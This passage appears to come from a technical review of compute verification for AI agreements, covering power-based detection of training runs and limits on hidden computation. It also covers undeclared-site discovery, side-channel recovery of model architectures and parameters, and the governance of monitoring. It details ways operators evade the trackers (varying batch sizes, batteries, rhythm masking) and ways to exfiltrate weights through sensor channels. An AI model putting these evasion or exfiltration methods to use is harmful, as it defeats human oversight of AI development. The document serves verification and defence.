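Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of hiding a training run from the tracker, at 46 settings in all. At 43 of these settings, the tracker still detected the run in at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows. Pausing for random intervals between training steps hid the run in at most 24 per cent of windows, and the same training took 2.6 times as long at that setting.

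Only one method worked well, and only in its extreme forms. The operator varies how much data the GPUs process before each update of the model, which breaks up the rhythm. The GPUs stay busy, so they process as much data per second as before, but the model learns less from it. The researchers explain this with a formula by McCandlish and others, in which the progress made by one update is proportional to

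B / (B + N)

where B is the amount of data behind the update and N depends on how much the data varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured an N of about 14 small batches. An update based on 64 batches then uses eight times as much data as one based on eight, but makes only about 2.3 times as much progress.

The overhead was measured by training a small, 30-million-parameter language model on an A100. The table shows two versions of the method.

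| | Five-minute windows missed | Extra computing to train equally well | Runs caught within an hour | Within six hours | Within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 55% | 267% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Version B | 73% | 93% | 44% | 75% | 87% |

Version B is better for the operator in every respect. After the researchers adjusted the training settings to suit it, its cost fell to 81 per cent. Nobody has measured the cost for a large model.

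To judge a whole day, the researchers combine the results of 288 windows. For each window they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows without a large run that score at least as high. They convert p into a factor, e = 1/(2√p), and multiply the factors together as the day goes on. A window with an ordinary score (p = 0.5) multiplies the total by 0.71, and a suspicious one (p = 0.01) multiplies it by 5. The alarm goes off if the total reaches 1,000. If there is no large run, the factors average 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the alarm went off three times.

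Watching for longer would not catch every run. Under version B, 13 per cent of the 200 simulated runs went undetected for the whole day, and for 25 of them the total does not tend to grow. The tracker did worst when the original rhythm was between about 0.9 and 1.3 hertz. The 87 per cent detection rate is an average over randomly chosen rhythms, so it may overstate the chance of catching an operator who knows the detector and picks a rhythm in that range.

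#### Other rhythms, and no rhythm at all

The tracker detects any regular rhythm, whatever its cause. Kimpson and colleagues also built classifiers that combined the tracker's score with other features, and tested them on five loads that were not training a model, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and an oscillating power controller. The classifiers labelled each load as training in at least 97 per cent of traces. Honest operators may run such loads, for instance to process a large batch of documents overnight.

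An inspector could keep a list of rhythms that a building's equipment is known to produce, but an operator who knew the list could move the training rhythm to one of those frequencies. The search also excludes training whose steps take longer than about three seconds or whose GPUs don't wait for one another. Longer frames would let the tracker search for slower rhythms but would not help it detect unsynchronised training.

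Batteries are a bigger problem, because a battery that discharges while the GPUs calculate and recharges while they pause can make the building's power draw look flat without slowing the training. The operator has to pay for the equipment, the wear and the energy lost in each cycle. The inspector can place a meter between the battery and the GPUs, or on the battery itself, since the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, however, a single meter for the building is no longer enough.

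Operators may install such batteries for innocent reasons, such as meeting a utility's rules for protecting the grid. According to Cheerla, the American utility Southern Company limits a facility's power fluctuations to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, a band that includes the tracker's whole range. A one-gigawatt site whose power fell by 30 per cent in every training step would exceed that limit many times over. Complying with the limit may therefore remove much of the signal that an inspector needs.

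#### From simulation to real buildings

The simulated training comes from the model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Its designers found that it broadly matched public power traces and the experience of data-centre engineers, but they couldn't test it precisely because operators keep facility measurements private. Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against real measurements. If real inference is more regular than they assume, the tracker will raise more false alarms.

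A test on one GPU can't settle the matter, because the GPU has no others to wait for. On a single A100, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent in the simulations.

Grid measurements provide some evidence that a workload's power oscillation can still be detected after passing through a building's power equipment. Cheerla describes a year of measurements by Dominion, a utility in Virginia, which showed an oscillation of about 0.40 hertz. The measurements showed that it came from a data-centre workload, although it had first looked like a grid stability fault. The frequency alone wouldn't prove that the workload was training, since Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100's own power controller oscillates at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz whenever its load varies.

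Training runs can also extend over several sites, whose power then rises and falls together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, look for this in the readings that utilities already collect from substations once a second. Their index measures how much of the variation at N substations follows a single shared pattern. If every pair of substations has the same correlation ρ, the index is

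(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For three substations, the index is 0.33 when their loads are independent, 0.87 when the correlation ρ between each pair of loads is 0.8, and 1 when the loads move in perfect step. The calculation also shows which substations contribute most. In tests on a simulated grid with three AI data centres, the index separated synchronised episodes from normal operation much better than chance. The method is meant to help grid operators plan reserves, but they must already know which substations serve data centres.

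### How much computation ran?

Many proposed agreements limit the total number of operations in a training run. A power meter measures energy, which is only a rough guide to the number of operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much computation an operator could hide from the meter.

β is the largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, divided by the machine's capacity. Capacity means the number of operations the machine could do during the observation if it ran at full speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the operator could hide work equal to a tenth of that capacity. The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran, which the inspector has to confirm in some other way.

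#### The energy limit

Suppose the operator declares D operations and secretly does H more. The total energy is

E = rD + qH + E₀

where r is the energy per declared operation, q is the energy per hidden operation and E₀ is the overhead. The inspector knows only a range for r and for E₀. The total therefore looks honest as long as it doesn't exceed what the declared work would need at the top of both ranges.

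An operator with something to hide runs the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the difference on hidden work. If r can vary by Δr and the overhead by ΔE₀, then

H ≤ (Δr × D + ΔE₀) / q

Dividing by the capacity C gives the first limit on β,

β(energy) = hΔr/q + ΔE₀/(qC)

where h = D/C is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. More declared work means more uncertainty about its energy, and so more cover for hidden work.

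#### The capacity limit

Hidden work also needs machine time. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the observation, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, then

β(capacity) = (1 − h)γ

The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two.

If a machine's declared work uses half its capacity and the hidden work uses a format that is twice as fast, the capacity limit is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. The operator can hide as many operations in the other half of the period as the machine could do in the whole period in the declared format.

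On an A100, the declared 16-bit work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Each hidden 8-bit operation added as little as 0.51 picojoules, not counting the power the chip would have drawn anyway. Overhead varied by up to 41.2 watts. With these figures, the energy limit is about 2.14h + 0.26, or 1.33 when h is 0.5. The capacity limit of 1 is lower, so β is 1.

The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity. Both limits are then 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared-format capacity. At full declared use, β falls to zero because no machine time is left.

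#### How much an operator can really hide

The 1.16 is an upper limit that a real machine may be unable to reach. It assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and it uses Nvidia's published peak speeds. With the speeds the researchers achieved, the limit would be 0.91.

An experiment compared pairs of ten-second runs to find out what is possible in practice. In the honest run, the GPU did the declared calculations on data that needed a lot of energy. In the dishonest run, it did the same number of calculations on data that needed less energy and used the energy saved for hidden work. The dishonest runs passed the inspector's test, and the most work hidden was 0.41 of capacity. The worst case for this GPU therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

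An inspector who knows more can lower the upper limit. In the table, each row adds a condition to those above it.

| Condition | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| The inspector confirms the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The inspector repeats the declared work on trusted hardware, at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as two language-model components that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
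| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Repeating the work helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed of the operator's GPU, which indirectly affects the energy used per operation. Otherwise, β stays near 1. Every figure below 1.16 in the table therefore assumes that the inspector knows the clock speed, but Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking it is ready for use. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the inspector's hardware uses almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. With hardware from another manufacturer, the limit might be about 0.54.

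Even 0.059 of a large site's computing can be a lot. Ten thousand A100s running at their published 16-bit speed for 90 days could do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and 5.9 per cent of that is 1.4 × 10²⁴. The strictest of the proposed agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The example assumes that the result for one GPU applies to a whole site, which nobody has shown. A building's meter also measures the power used for cooling and lost in the power equipment, which would make the overhead harder to estimate.

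#### Why detecting a run is easier than measuring it

The tracker needs only the pattern of rises and falls in power. A constant overhead doesn't affect this pattern, and neither does a meter that always reads 5 per cent too high. To disguise the pattern, the operator has to change the training job or buy equipment that smooths the power. An inspector who wants to count operations, however, has to calculate them from the energy used, and the operator can change the energy used per operation just by choosing different data for the declared work.

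A longer observation also helps the tracker more. Each new window can add evidence of a training run, but β stays the same because the unexplained energy and the machine's capacity grow at the same rate. An operator who can hide 41% of capacity can hide 41 days of full-speed work in every 100.

An inspector who detects a run can still calculate a rough maximum size by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the length of the run. This may be enough to show that a run at a small site was within the legal limit, but at a large site the maximum could be far above the limit even if the run itself was permitted.

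### Can a utility find an unknown AI site?

The tracker and the bound on hidden work are useful only at sites that inspectors know about. Utilities might help find other sites, since they know how much electricity each customer uses. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, while an AI data centre can draw a large, steady load around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well this pattern would identify AI sites of different sizes, measured in Nvidia H100 GPUs or their equivalent.

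| Size of site | Power | Data centres worldwide above this power | Other customers with steady loads | What a satellite might show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, large hospitals and campuses | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| 1,000 GPUs | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Chillers like those on many other buildings |
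| 100 GPUs | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Medium-sized businesses | Nothing distinctive |

A utility would notice a 10-megawatt load, but it could not tell from the size alone what the customer was doing. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. An AI company could plausibly explain its electricity use by claiming that its site was a cryptocurrency mine.

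A faster meter might help to separate them. The utility could measure each suspicious customer's power several times a second and run the Viterbi tracker on the readings. The tracker's false-alarm rate is one in 1,000 per site, but that figure comes from simulated data centres, and nobody has tested the tracker on smelters or cryptocurrency mines. The tracker would also miss an undeclared site that only ran inference.

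#### Sites that make their own electricity

A site that generates its own power needn't appear in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly easy way to hide a data centre at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generators could make off-grid sites common, which would make being off-grid less suspicious.

A state might be able to generate enough power for one of the largest sites in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the consumption of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Powering a site in secret is also getting easier, because computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing would need about 32 megawatts after three years.

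*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more optimistic about using electricity to find hidden sites. Satellites can see the transmission lines that supply large industrial plants, and according to the proposal, it is unlikely that any large data centre today gets its power through buried lines. Investigators can visit any site they find with unusually high consumption. The argument is good when applied to large sites connected to the grid, but much weaker for a site that has its own generators or whose consumption seems normal for its stated business.

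Getting the records can also be difficult. A government that wants to catch a private company hiding a site can ask the utility for help, but if the government itself is hiding the site, foreign inspectors can hardly rely on a utility it controls.

#### Combining electricity data with other evidence

Satellite images can fill some of the gaps, since they don't require the utility's help. Cooling towers on a small building are suspicious, for example, because they are usually found on much larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an image classifier by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four below that size. They caution that their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

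Electricity records may expose a site that looks like an ordinary warehouse from above, and images may expose one that has its own power station. A determined state could try to evade both by building underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) judges a hidden underwater site with 100,000 H100s technically feasible, though the frequent repairs that large training runs need would be very difficult there. Repairs would be much easier in an underground site with its own power supply, and the builders could disguise the excavation as mining. Underwater microphones might detect the underwater site, and vibration sensors the underground one, but investigators would need to place the sensors nearby.

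Other investigations start from the equipment. Data centres buy many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests examining their suppliers' records. Koopmanschap and Barten use public estimates of chip ownership to work out how large a hidden site could be. The research organisation Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They conclude that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

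## What monitoring data reveal and how they can be protected

A sensor that can distinguish training from cryptocurrency mining can also help a spy. *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (Arefin and Serwadda, 2024) describes a small current sensor that plugs into a computer's USB or HDMI port. The port shares a power supply with the GPU, so a heavy job on the GPU slightly disturbs the current at the port. The researchers could tell from these disturbances which family of neural network the GPU was running or which video it was displaying. They designed the sensor for a dishonest cleaner or employee, but suggested that a computer's owner could also use it to detect malware.

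An operator or inspector who fits sensors throughout a data centre therefore creates recordings that a spy would otherwise have to make. How much protection the recordings need depends on what someone could learn from them.

### Recovering a model's architecture

A model's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers. It is easier to recover than the parameters because each layer occupies the GPU for a noticeable time, while a single parameter affects only a tiny part of the calculation.

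Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, recovered neural network architectures from radio emissions. Parts of a GPU constantly emit radio signals, whose strength changes as the GPU reads and writes memory. Different layers use memory in different patterns, so a recording shows the layers in sequence. The researchers recorded the signals with an antenna and receiver that fit in a backpack, then used a neural network to translate the recordings into lists of layers.

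Tests of the method covered five consumer Nvidia cards and 260 architectures absent from the network's training data. The method identified layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and their settings, such as size, with 94.0 per cent. In a separate test on one card, layer accuracy fell from about 87 per cent at five metres to 42 per cent at seven. A concrete wall made little difference. Changing the hardware had a larger effect, with layer accuracy averaging 70.5 per cent when the network had been trained on a different generation of GPU.

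The stolen architectures were good enough to use. Four reconstructed image-recognition networks, trained from scratch, each performed within about one percentage point of the original. An attacker can also use such a copy to design images that fool the original. The success rate of these attacks was about 20 percentage points higher than that of attacks designed using a mixture of standard networks.

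All of this took place on desktop computers with one GPU each, and Xiao and colleagues left systems with several GPUs to future work. A data centre is a harder target because many machines running at once partly mask one another's emissions, as *Background on TEMPEST*, a memo from the US Congressional Research Service, points out (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026). However, a monitoring probe on one GPU's cable removes that protection by separating the GPU's signal from the others.

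### Parameters and users' text

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) uses correlation power analysis to try to recover a model's parameters. The attacker lists the possible values of one parameter and calculates how much energy the GPU would use with each value on many known inputs. The energy calculated for the correct value should match the measurements best. The method worked on a small Nvidia module running a two-layer image network, with a probe held directly over the exposed chip.

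The researchers then placed an antenna behind glass, one metre from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer card. The card ran a Llama language model with about a billion parameters. They tried to recover one parameter in each of three parts of the model, assuming they already knew the seven other parameters in the same calculation. That left 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct values ranked near the top.

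An attacker who does not know the seven neighbours might have to test up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations for each parameter. Horvath and colleagues call exploiting the long-range leak "not yet practical". The risk is greater for a company that adapts a public model by training a small set of extra parameters, because a thief needs only those.

Users' text may leak too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work by Ding and others (2025) and by Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) on reconstructing text from mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, so the choice of sub-networks reveals something about the token. To read text from a supply cable this way, a spy would first have to work out those choices from the current drawn by the whole GPU, which would probably be difficult.

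The length of an answer is much easier to recover than its content. In Horvath and colleagues' recordings, each generated token appears as a separate burst of activity. The bursts last longer when the GPU handles more requests together, so the recordings also roughly show how busy the service is.

### What even a slow meter shows

Even a slow sensor can reveal business secrets. Suppose a rack draws 100 kilowatts when busy and 30 when idle, and its meter records only hourly averages. An average of 65 kilowatts over a week suggests that the rack was busy about half the time. With such figures for every rack, a competitor could estimate how much spare capacity the operator has.

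The same records may show when a large training run began and ended. A competitor could use the run's length to estimate an upper limit on the computing used to train a model that the company hasn't announced. If thousands of racks suddenly fall to idle and recover six hours later, there has probably been an outage. A saboteur could learn when the site is close to its power limit, which is the best time to overload a shared supply.

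Utilities and landlords already hold some of this information because they bill for electricity. New meters add detail about individual racks, and their data may reach people who did not have it before, such as foreign inspectors.

### Suppressing the emissions

Jaikaran and Benson list four ways in which the US government has tried to prevent such leaks:

- **Distance** keeps eavesdroppers hundreds of feet away, where the signal is weak.
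- **Shielding** puts metal around a device or a whole room.
- **Masking** runs many devices at once so that their signals overlap.
- **Filtering** removes part of the signal or adds something that interferes with it.

Encryption protects the data in storage and on the network, but a GPU normally has to decrypt them before it can use them in a calculation. Computing directly on encrypted data is possible but considerably slower.

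The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for radio shielding around every "Red Zone", the part of a site that stores or processes protected models. The zone's walls must also block sound, its equipment must use cables instead of wireless links, and dedicated power conditioning must prevent outsiders from analysing the power line. Racks that run the most sensitive models need their own shielded enclosures, built to the US National Security Agency's NSA 94-106 specification.

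An operator may struggle to find out exactly what these rules require. Jaikaran and Benson report that the technical specifications for controlling emissions are not public, and they found no uniform policy across the federal government. Two members of Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate whether the government and electronics manufacturers have adequate defences (Office of Congresswoman Shontel Brown, *Brown, Wyden Urge Federal Watchdog to Investigate an Unmonitored Surveillance Technique*, 2026).

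Metal is very effective at blocking radio waves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) cites tests in which enclosures designed to NSA 94-106 weakened signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. This is harder to achieve with AI racks because they need openings for air, cooling water, power cables and optical fibres.

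Low-frequency magnetic fields are another exception. MIRI cites measurements in which a centimetre of copper hardly weakened fields below 200 hertz. Gargiulo and Kulp could best distinguish the phases of training in this same range. These fields fade quickly with distance, so keeping people away from the racks is a better defence than metal shielding.

#### How much can still leak

Complete suppression is impractical, so a designer has to decide how much leakage to accept. The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry information,

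C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

where C is the number of bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the available frequency range in hertz), and SNR is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise.

MIRI applies the formula to an operator who has agreed to inspections but tries to smuggle data past them. Filters on power cables have to pass the electricity supply, and commercial ones typically also pass frequencies in the kilohertz range. MIRI assumes a bandwidth of 10 kilohertz. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the limit is 10,000 × log₂(2), or 10,000 bits a second. The table extends the example to a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each.

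| Signal power divided by noise power | Maximum rate through one cable | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66,600 bits a second | 97 days |
| 1 | 10,000 bits a second | 1.8 years |
| 0.01 | 144 bits a second | About 120 years |

Suppression that cuts the signal-to-noise ratio from 100 to 10 only about halves the data rate, but a cut from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces it almost tenfold. The rate also depends on the number of cables. MIRI counts 64 for a group of eight racks, and a smuggler who could use them all at a ratio of 1 would get the model out in ten days. A 256-bit encryption key would take less than two seconds to transmit, even at 144 bits a second.

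These rates apply to someone who deliberately encodes a message. An accidental leak usually carries far less useful information, as the two million recordings in the *Kraken* experiment illustrate. The formula still helps the owner of the secrets, because no analysis can extract information faster than the channel carries it.

MIRI proposes lowering the ratio further by jamming, or deliberately transmitting noise. Xiao and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect when they put a busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the GPU. Accuracy on layers fell from 97.1 to 88.4 per cent, but recovered almost completely when they moved the router two metres away. A stronger jammer could disrupt nearby communications, so MIRI would put it inside a metal enclosure.

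MIRI estimates that the components for such defences would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. The estimate is based on three weeks of research and excludes guards and inspections. The price of power filters is especially uncertain. Nobody has built a prototype of the proposed design.

### When the shield also stops the inspector

Suppression that keeps a signal from a spy also keeps it from any honest sensor outside the shield.

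| Protection | Sensor that loses the signal | Sensor that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Metal enclosure around the racks | Antenna outside the enclosure | Antenna or current probe inside |
| Filter on the power cable | Fast meter on the grid side of the filter | Fast probe between the filter and the GPU; slow meter on either side |
| Batteries that smooth the power draw | Meter for the whole building | Meter between the batteries and the GPUs |
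| Jamming | Ordinary antenna near the jammer | Antenna that subtracts the known noise; current probe with a filter against the jamming |

A filter that blocks only high frequencies would leave the one-second rhythm of training intact, so a slow building meter could still detect a large run. The power conditioning in the SL5 draft may be a bigger obstacle, because it is meant to prevent power-line analysis, the method an inspector with a building meter would use. If the conditioning includes enough energy storage to flatten the rhythm, the meter loses most of its usefulness.

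For operator-run monitoring, the conflict is easy to resolve. The operator owns both the shield and the sensors, and can put the sensors inside.

An outside inspector can't tell from a shield whether the operator is honest, because a dishonest operator can give the same good reasons for installing it as an honest one. The inspector and operator would therefore need to agree on sensor locations before the operator builds the shield, since adding cables later means making new holes in it.

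Access would also be difficult. Under the SL5 draft, only people with the operator's highest clearance may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. Someone with that clearance must escort everyone else at all times. An inspector might accept this, but would then have to install and repair the sensors while the operator's staff watched.

### Putting sensors inside

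MIRI suggests placing some sensors where a signal starts, before any shielding weakens it. A current probe inside the enclosure would likewise receive the GPU's full signal. But the operator has to be sure that the probe isn't a spying device, and the inspector has to be sure that the operator hasn't altered it.

Both sides could open a random sample of the sensors. If a share p of them has been altered and every inspection of an altered sensor finds the fault, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

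P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the sensors have been altered, opening 50 gives inspectors a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one altered sensor. This figure assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered sensor, which is optimistic, particularly if a state's intelligence service did the work.

The sensor's data cable could itself be used to leak data. A malicious program could vary a GPU's power use to encode a message in the sensor's readings, which an accomplice outside could then read. A probe that takes ten million 16-bit readings a second produces 160 million bits a second for each GPU. The SL5 draft limits how much data can leave the most protected part of the network, and the sensor's cable would have to count towards that limit.

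### Taking fewer readings

A much slower probe would probably be enough, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost only about two percentage points of accuracy with 1/256 as many readings, or about 38,000 a second. The lowest accuracy, 92.1 per cent, came at twice that rate, so some of the variation is probably chance. With 16-bit readings, the slower rate cuts the data from about 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day to 6.6 gigabytes. It also lowers the Shannon–Hartley limit 256-fold if the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same.

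The slower trace should protect parameters well because it would lose the fine details that Horvath and colleagues needed. They took 20 billion readings a second with the probe over the chip and four million a second with the distant antenna.

The model's architecture is probably less safe. At 38,000 readings a second, a half-millisecond kernel still spans 19 readings, which may be enough to show where one layer ends and the next begins. Gargiulo and Kulp tested how well the reduced recordings identified workloads but did not test how well they hid architectures. An operator would want that tested before handing over any data.

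An even slower meter would hide the layers. The simulated detector for large training runs needs only two readings a second, but even those show utilisation, schedules and outages. Lowering the rate further cannot completely prevent such disclosure, because any monitor that detects training also reveals when it happens.

A sensor slowed by skipping readings may still leak some of the secret information, because aliasing turns fast oscillations into false slow ones. An electrical filter in front of the digitiser removes the fast signal before anyone can record it, so an intruder who takes over the sensor's software can't recover that signal by raising the sampling rate.

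### Sending only a score

The sensor itself could also analyse the current and send out only the result. Kimpson's monitor for declared work, for example, produces one score a second. If each score has eight bits, a malicious program that controlled every score would need more than 2,000 years to send the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 32 seconds to send a 256-bit key. If the sensor sent only "alarm" or "no alarm" once a minute, sending the key would take more than four hours.

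Keeping only the scores best protects the owner's secrets, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. Inspectors can't tell from a score why an alarm went off, and they can't reanalyse it when someone invents a better detector. For example, Gargiulo and Kulp needed their recordings to develop the rule that catches hidden optimizer updates, and inspectors who had kept only the old scores could not apply that rule to past activity.

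The sensor's software also becomes critical, because an operator who can change it can make the sensor report a low score regardless of the current. On-chip telemetry has the same weakness. Both sides would have to examine the software, and neither should be able to update it alone.

### Deleting recordings and sharing the key

A compromise is to keep the recordings inside the protected zone for a short time and the scores for much longer. The sensor might overwrite its recordings after a day but save the hours around any alarm. A thief would then find one day of data instead of a year's, and would have fewer recordings to average when looking for faint signals. However, some intruders stay hidden for months, and by the time anyone finds them, the recordings of their first activities would be gone.

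Split custody can protect the recordings that remain. The SL5 draft already calls for two people to authorise the most sensitive operations on models, and suggests enforcing this by dividing cryptographic secrets between them. The same approach could work for sensor data.

The sensor encrypts a recording with a random key K. It gives the operator another random string A of the same length, gives the inspector B = K ⊕ A, and then erases K. The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If K is 1011 and A is 0110, then B is 1101. Neither A nor B alone reveals anything about K, but A ⊕ B recovers it.

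When the operator runs the monitoring, the two halves could go to the security team and to the tenant whose job was running, so that neither could read the trace alone. A tenant suspected of misuse might refuse to provide its half, but its contract could require it to cooperate.

Refusal is a more serious problem in outside verification. An operator with something to hide could withhold its half of the key or claim to have lost it, and the inspector would have an alarm but no way to read the recording. The key could instead be divided among the operator, the inspector and a neutral third party so that any two could open the recording. The operator would then have to accept that the other two could read its data without its consent.

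## Which companies and agencies must take part

A power sensor is of little use unless someone can install it, someone can explain its readings and someone has the authority to act on them. In most AI data centres, no single company can do all three.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centres. Tenants want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their parameters, and operators want to protect the site from harmful code that tenants may run. Each party may therefore withhold information that another needs to judge an alarm. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's commentary, Guo and Tomlinson's draft treats security as a shared responsibility but places more emphasis on operators.

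The draft covers only the computing equipment and leaves power and cooling to a separate project. Power monitoring does not fit fully within either, because its sensors are on the electrical equipment but its alarms concern the computers. Research has a similar gap. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) observes that engineers often study the path from the grid to the chip in separate pieces, divided by physical and institutional boundaries.

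### What each party can contribute

| Party | What it can measure | What it knows | What it can do about an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Telemetry from the GPUs running its jobs | What its code does and when it should run | Explain or stop the job |
| Cloud operator | Power of servers and racks; current in each GPU's cable if it fits probes | Which customer has rented which machines | Disconnect servers or suspend the customer |
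| Colocation landlord | Power of each rack or circuit | Who rents the space and who has entered the building | Question the tenant; cut the power if the contract allows it |
| Chip maker | Its own chips in its laboratory | The chips' internal design and firmware | Examine a suspect chip; correct the firmware |
| Supplier of power or cooling equipment | The condition of its equipment, if the customer shares the data | How its meters and machines go wrong | Check or replace a meter |
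| Utility or grid operator | Power of the whole site | Faults elsewhere on the grid | Confirm a grid fault; disconnect the site in an emergency |
| Security agency | Nothing on site without permission or legal authority | Methods and targets of foreign attackers | Help to investigate; warn other companies |
| Standards body | Nothing on site | How to test sensors consistently | Nothing at the time; improve the requirements later |
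| Independent auditor | Whatever its contract allows | How several companies run their monitoring | Test the sensors and report the result |

One advantage of the utility's meter is that the operator doesn't control it. But such meters record cumulative consumption at long intervals, so a utility can't tell which devices are using the power or why (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, *From Barrier to Bridge*, 2026). Even a large training run looks flat in hourly readings, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026).

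A grid operator can still explain some alarms. Bashir and colleagues report that in July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre load to disconnect within seconds. A security team looking only at its own building's meter might have suspected sabotage, but the grid operator could have told it about the fault.

Chip makers have no sensors at their customers' sites, but they know best why a chip draws power as it does. IAPS notes that AI chip designs are proprietary, which makes their side channels hard for independent researchers to study. If idle GPUs start to draw power in short bursts, the manufacturer may be the only party that can tell whether a firmware update is responsible. Equipment suppliers can help in a similar way by warning customers in advance about errors in their meters. Meta's engineers needed an oscilloscope to discover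 that the meters in their racks read too high.

Auditors are better at checking the monitoring system than at responding to alarms. Guo and Tomlinson point out that a conventional audit examines a system at one moment, while the software and data in an AI data centre change constantly. An auditor could still repeat Kimpson's positive control, an undeclared test job, on each visit. A common standard for such tests would make results from different sites comparable.

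### Three ownership arrangements

| | Developer owns the site | Developer rents from a cloud company | Tenant keeps its own servers in a landlord's building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can fit a probe inside the rack? | Developer | Cloud company | Tenant |
| Who reads the rack's power meter? | Developer | Cloud company | Usually the landlord |
| Who knows which jobs should be running? | Developer | Developer | Tenant |
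| Who can cut the power? | Developer | Cloud company | Landlord or tenant |

A developer that owns its site can compare a sensor's readings with its job schedule without asking anyone. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes this arrangement furthest, with a single plan that covers every layer of security, from the building to the circuits. The design limits connectivity, software changes and physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would suit a signature check well, because the operator would rarely need new recordings of declared work. However, a developer that runs everything itself also evaluates its own alarms, and nobody outside the company may notice if it makes mistakes.

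When a developer rents from a cloud company, the sensors and the job records belong to different firms. The cloud company knows that a customer has rented 500 GPUs but may not know whether the customer planned to train a model on them on a given night. It knows even less if it rents out whole servers without any of its own software on them. Guo and Tomlinson add that several customers may share one accelerator. A probe on that accelerator's cable would record their combined work, so checking a signature would require knowing what each customer was running.

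#### What a landlord can measure

Sen Gupta, Talukder and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Low-Cost Server Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Conducted EMI*, explain that colocation landlords typically meter the circuits that feed each rack, to bill tenants and check that none exceeds the agreed peak. The landlords have no access to the racks, so they can't meter individual servers or read their telemetry. If ten servers draw five kilowatts between them, the landlord can't tell whether all ten are half busy or five are fully busy and the rest are off.

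The researchers found a way to measure each server's power consumption from outside the rack. Inside a server's power supply, a circuit switches on and off 50,000 to 150,000 times a second to shape the current it draws from the mains. The switching leaves a faint ripple on the voltage of the shared supply, and the ripple changes with the server's power consumption. Small manufacturing differences give each power supply a slightly different switching frequency, so one voltage sensor can record all the ripples and software can separate them. In a five-day test on ten Dell and Lenovo servers, the average error was below 7 per cent.

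This is much cheaper than the alternatives. A power strip that meters every outlet costs about $80 per server, and some manufacturers' built-in systems cost between $400 and $2,800. Fitting new power strips also means restarting the servers.

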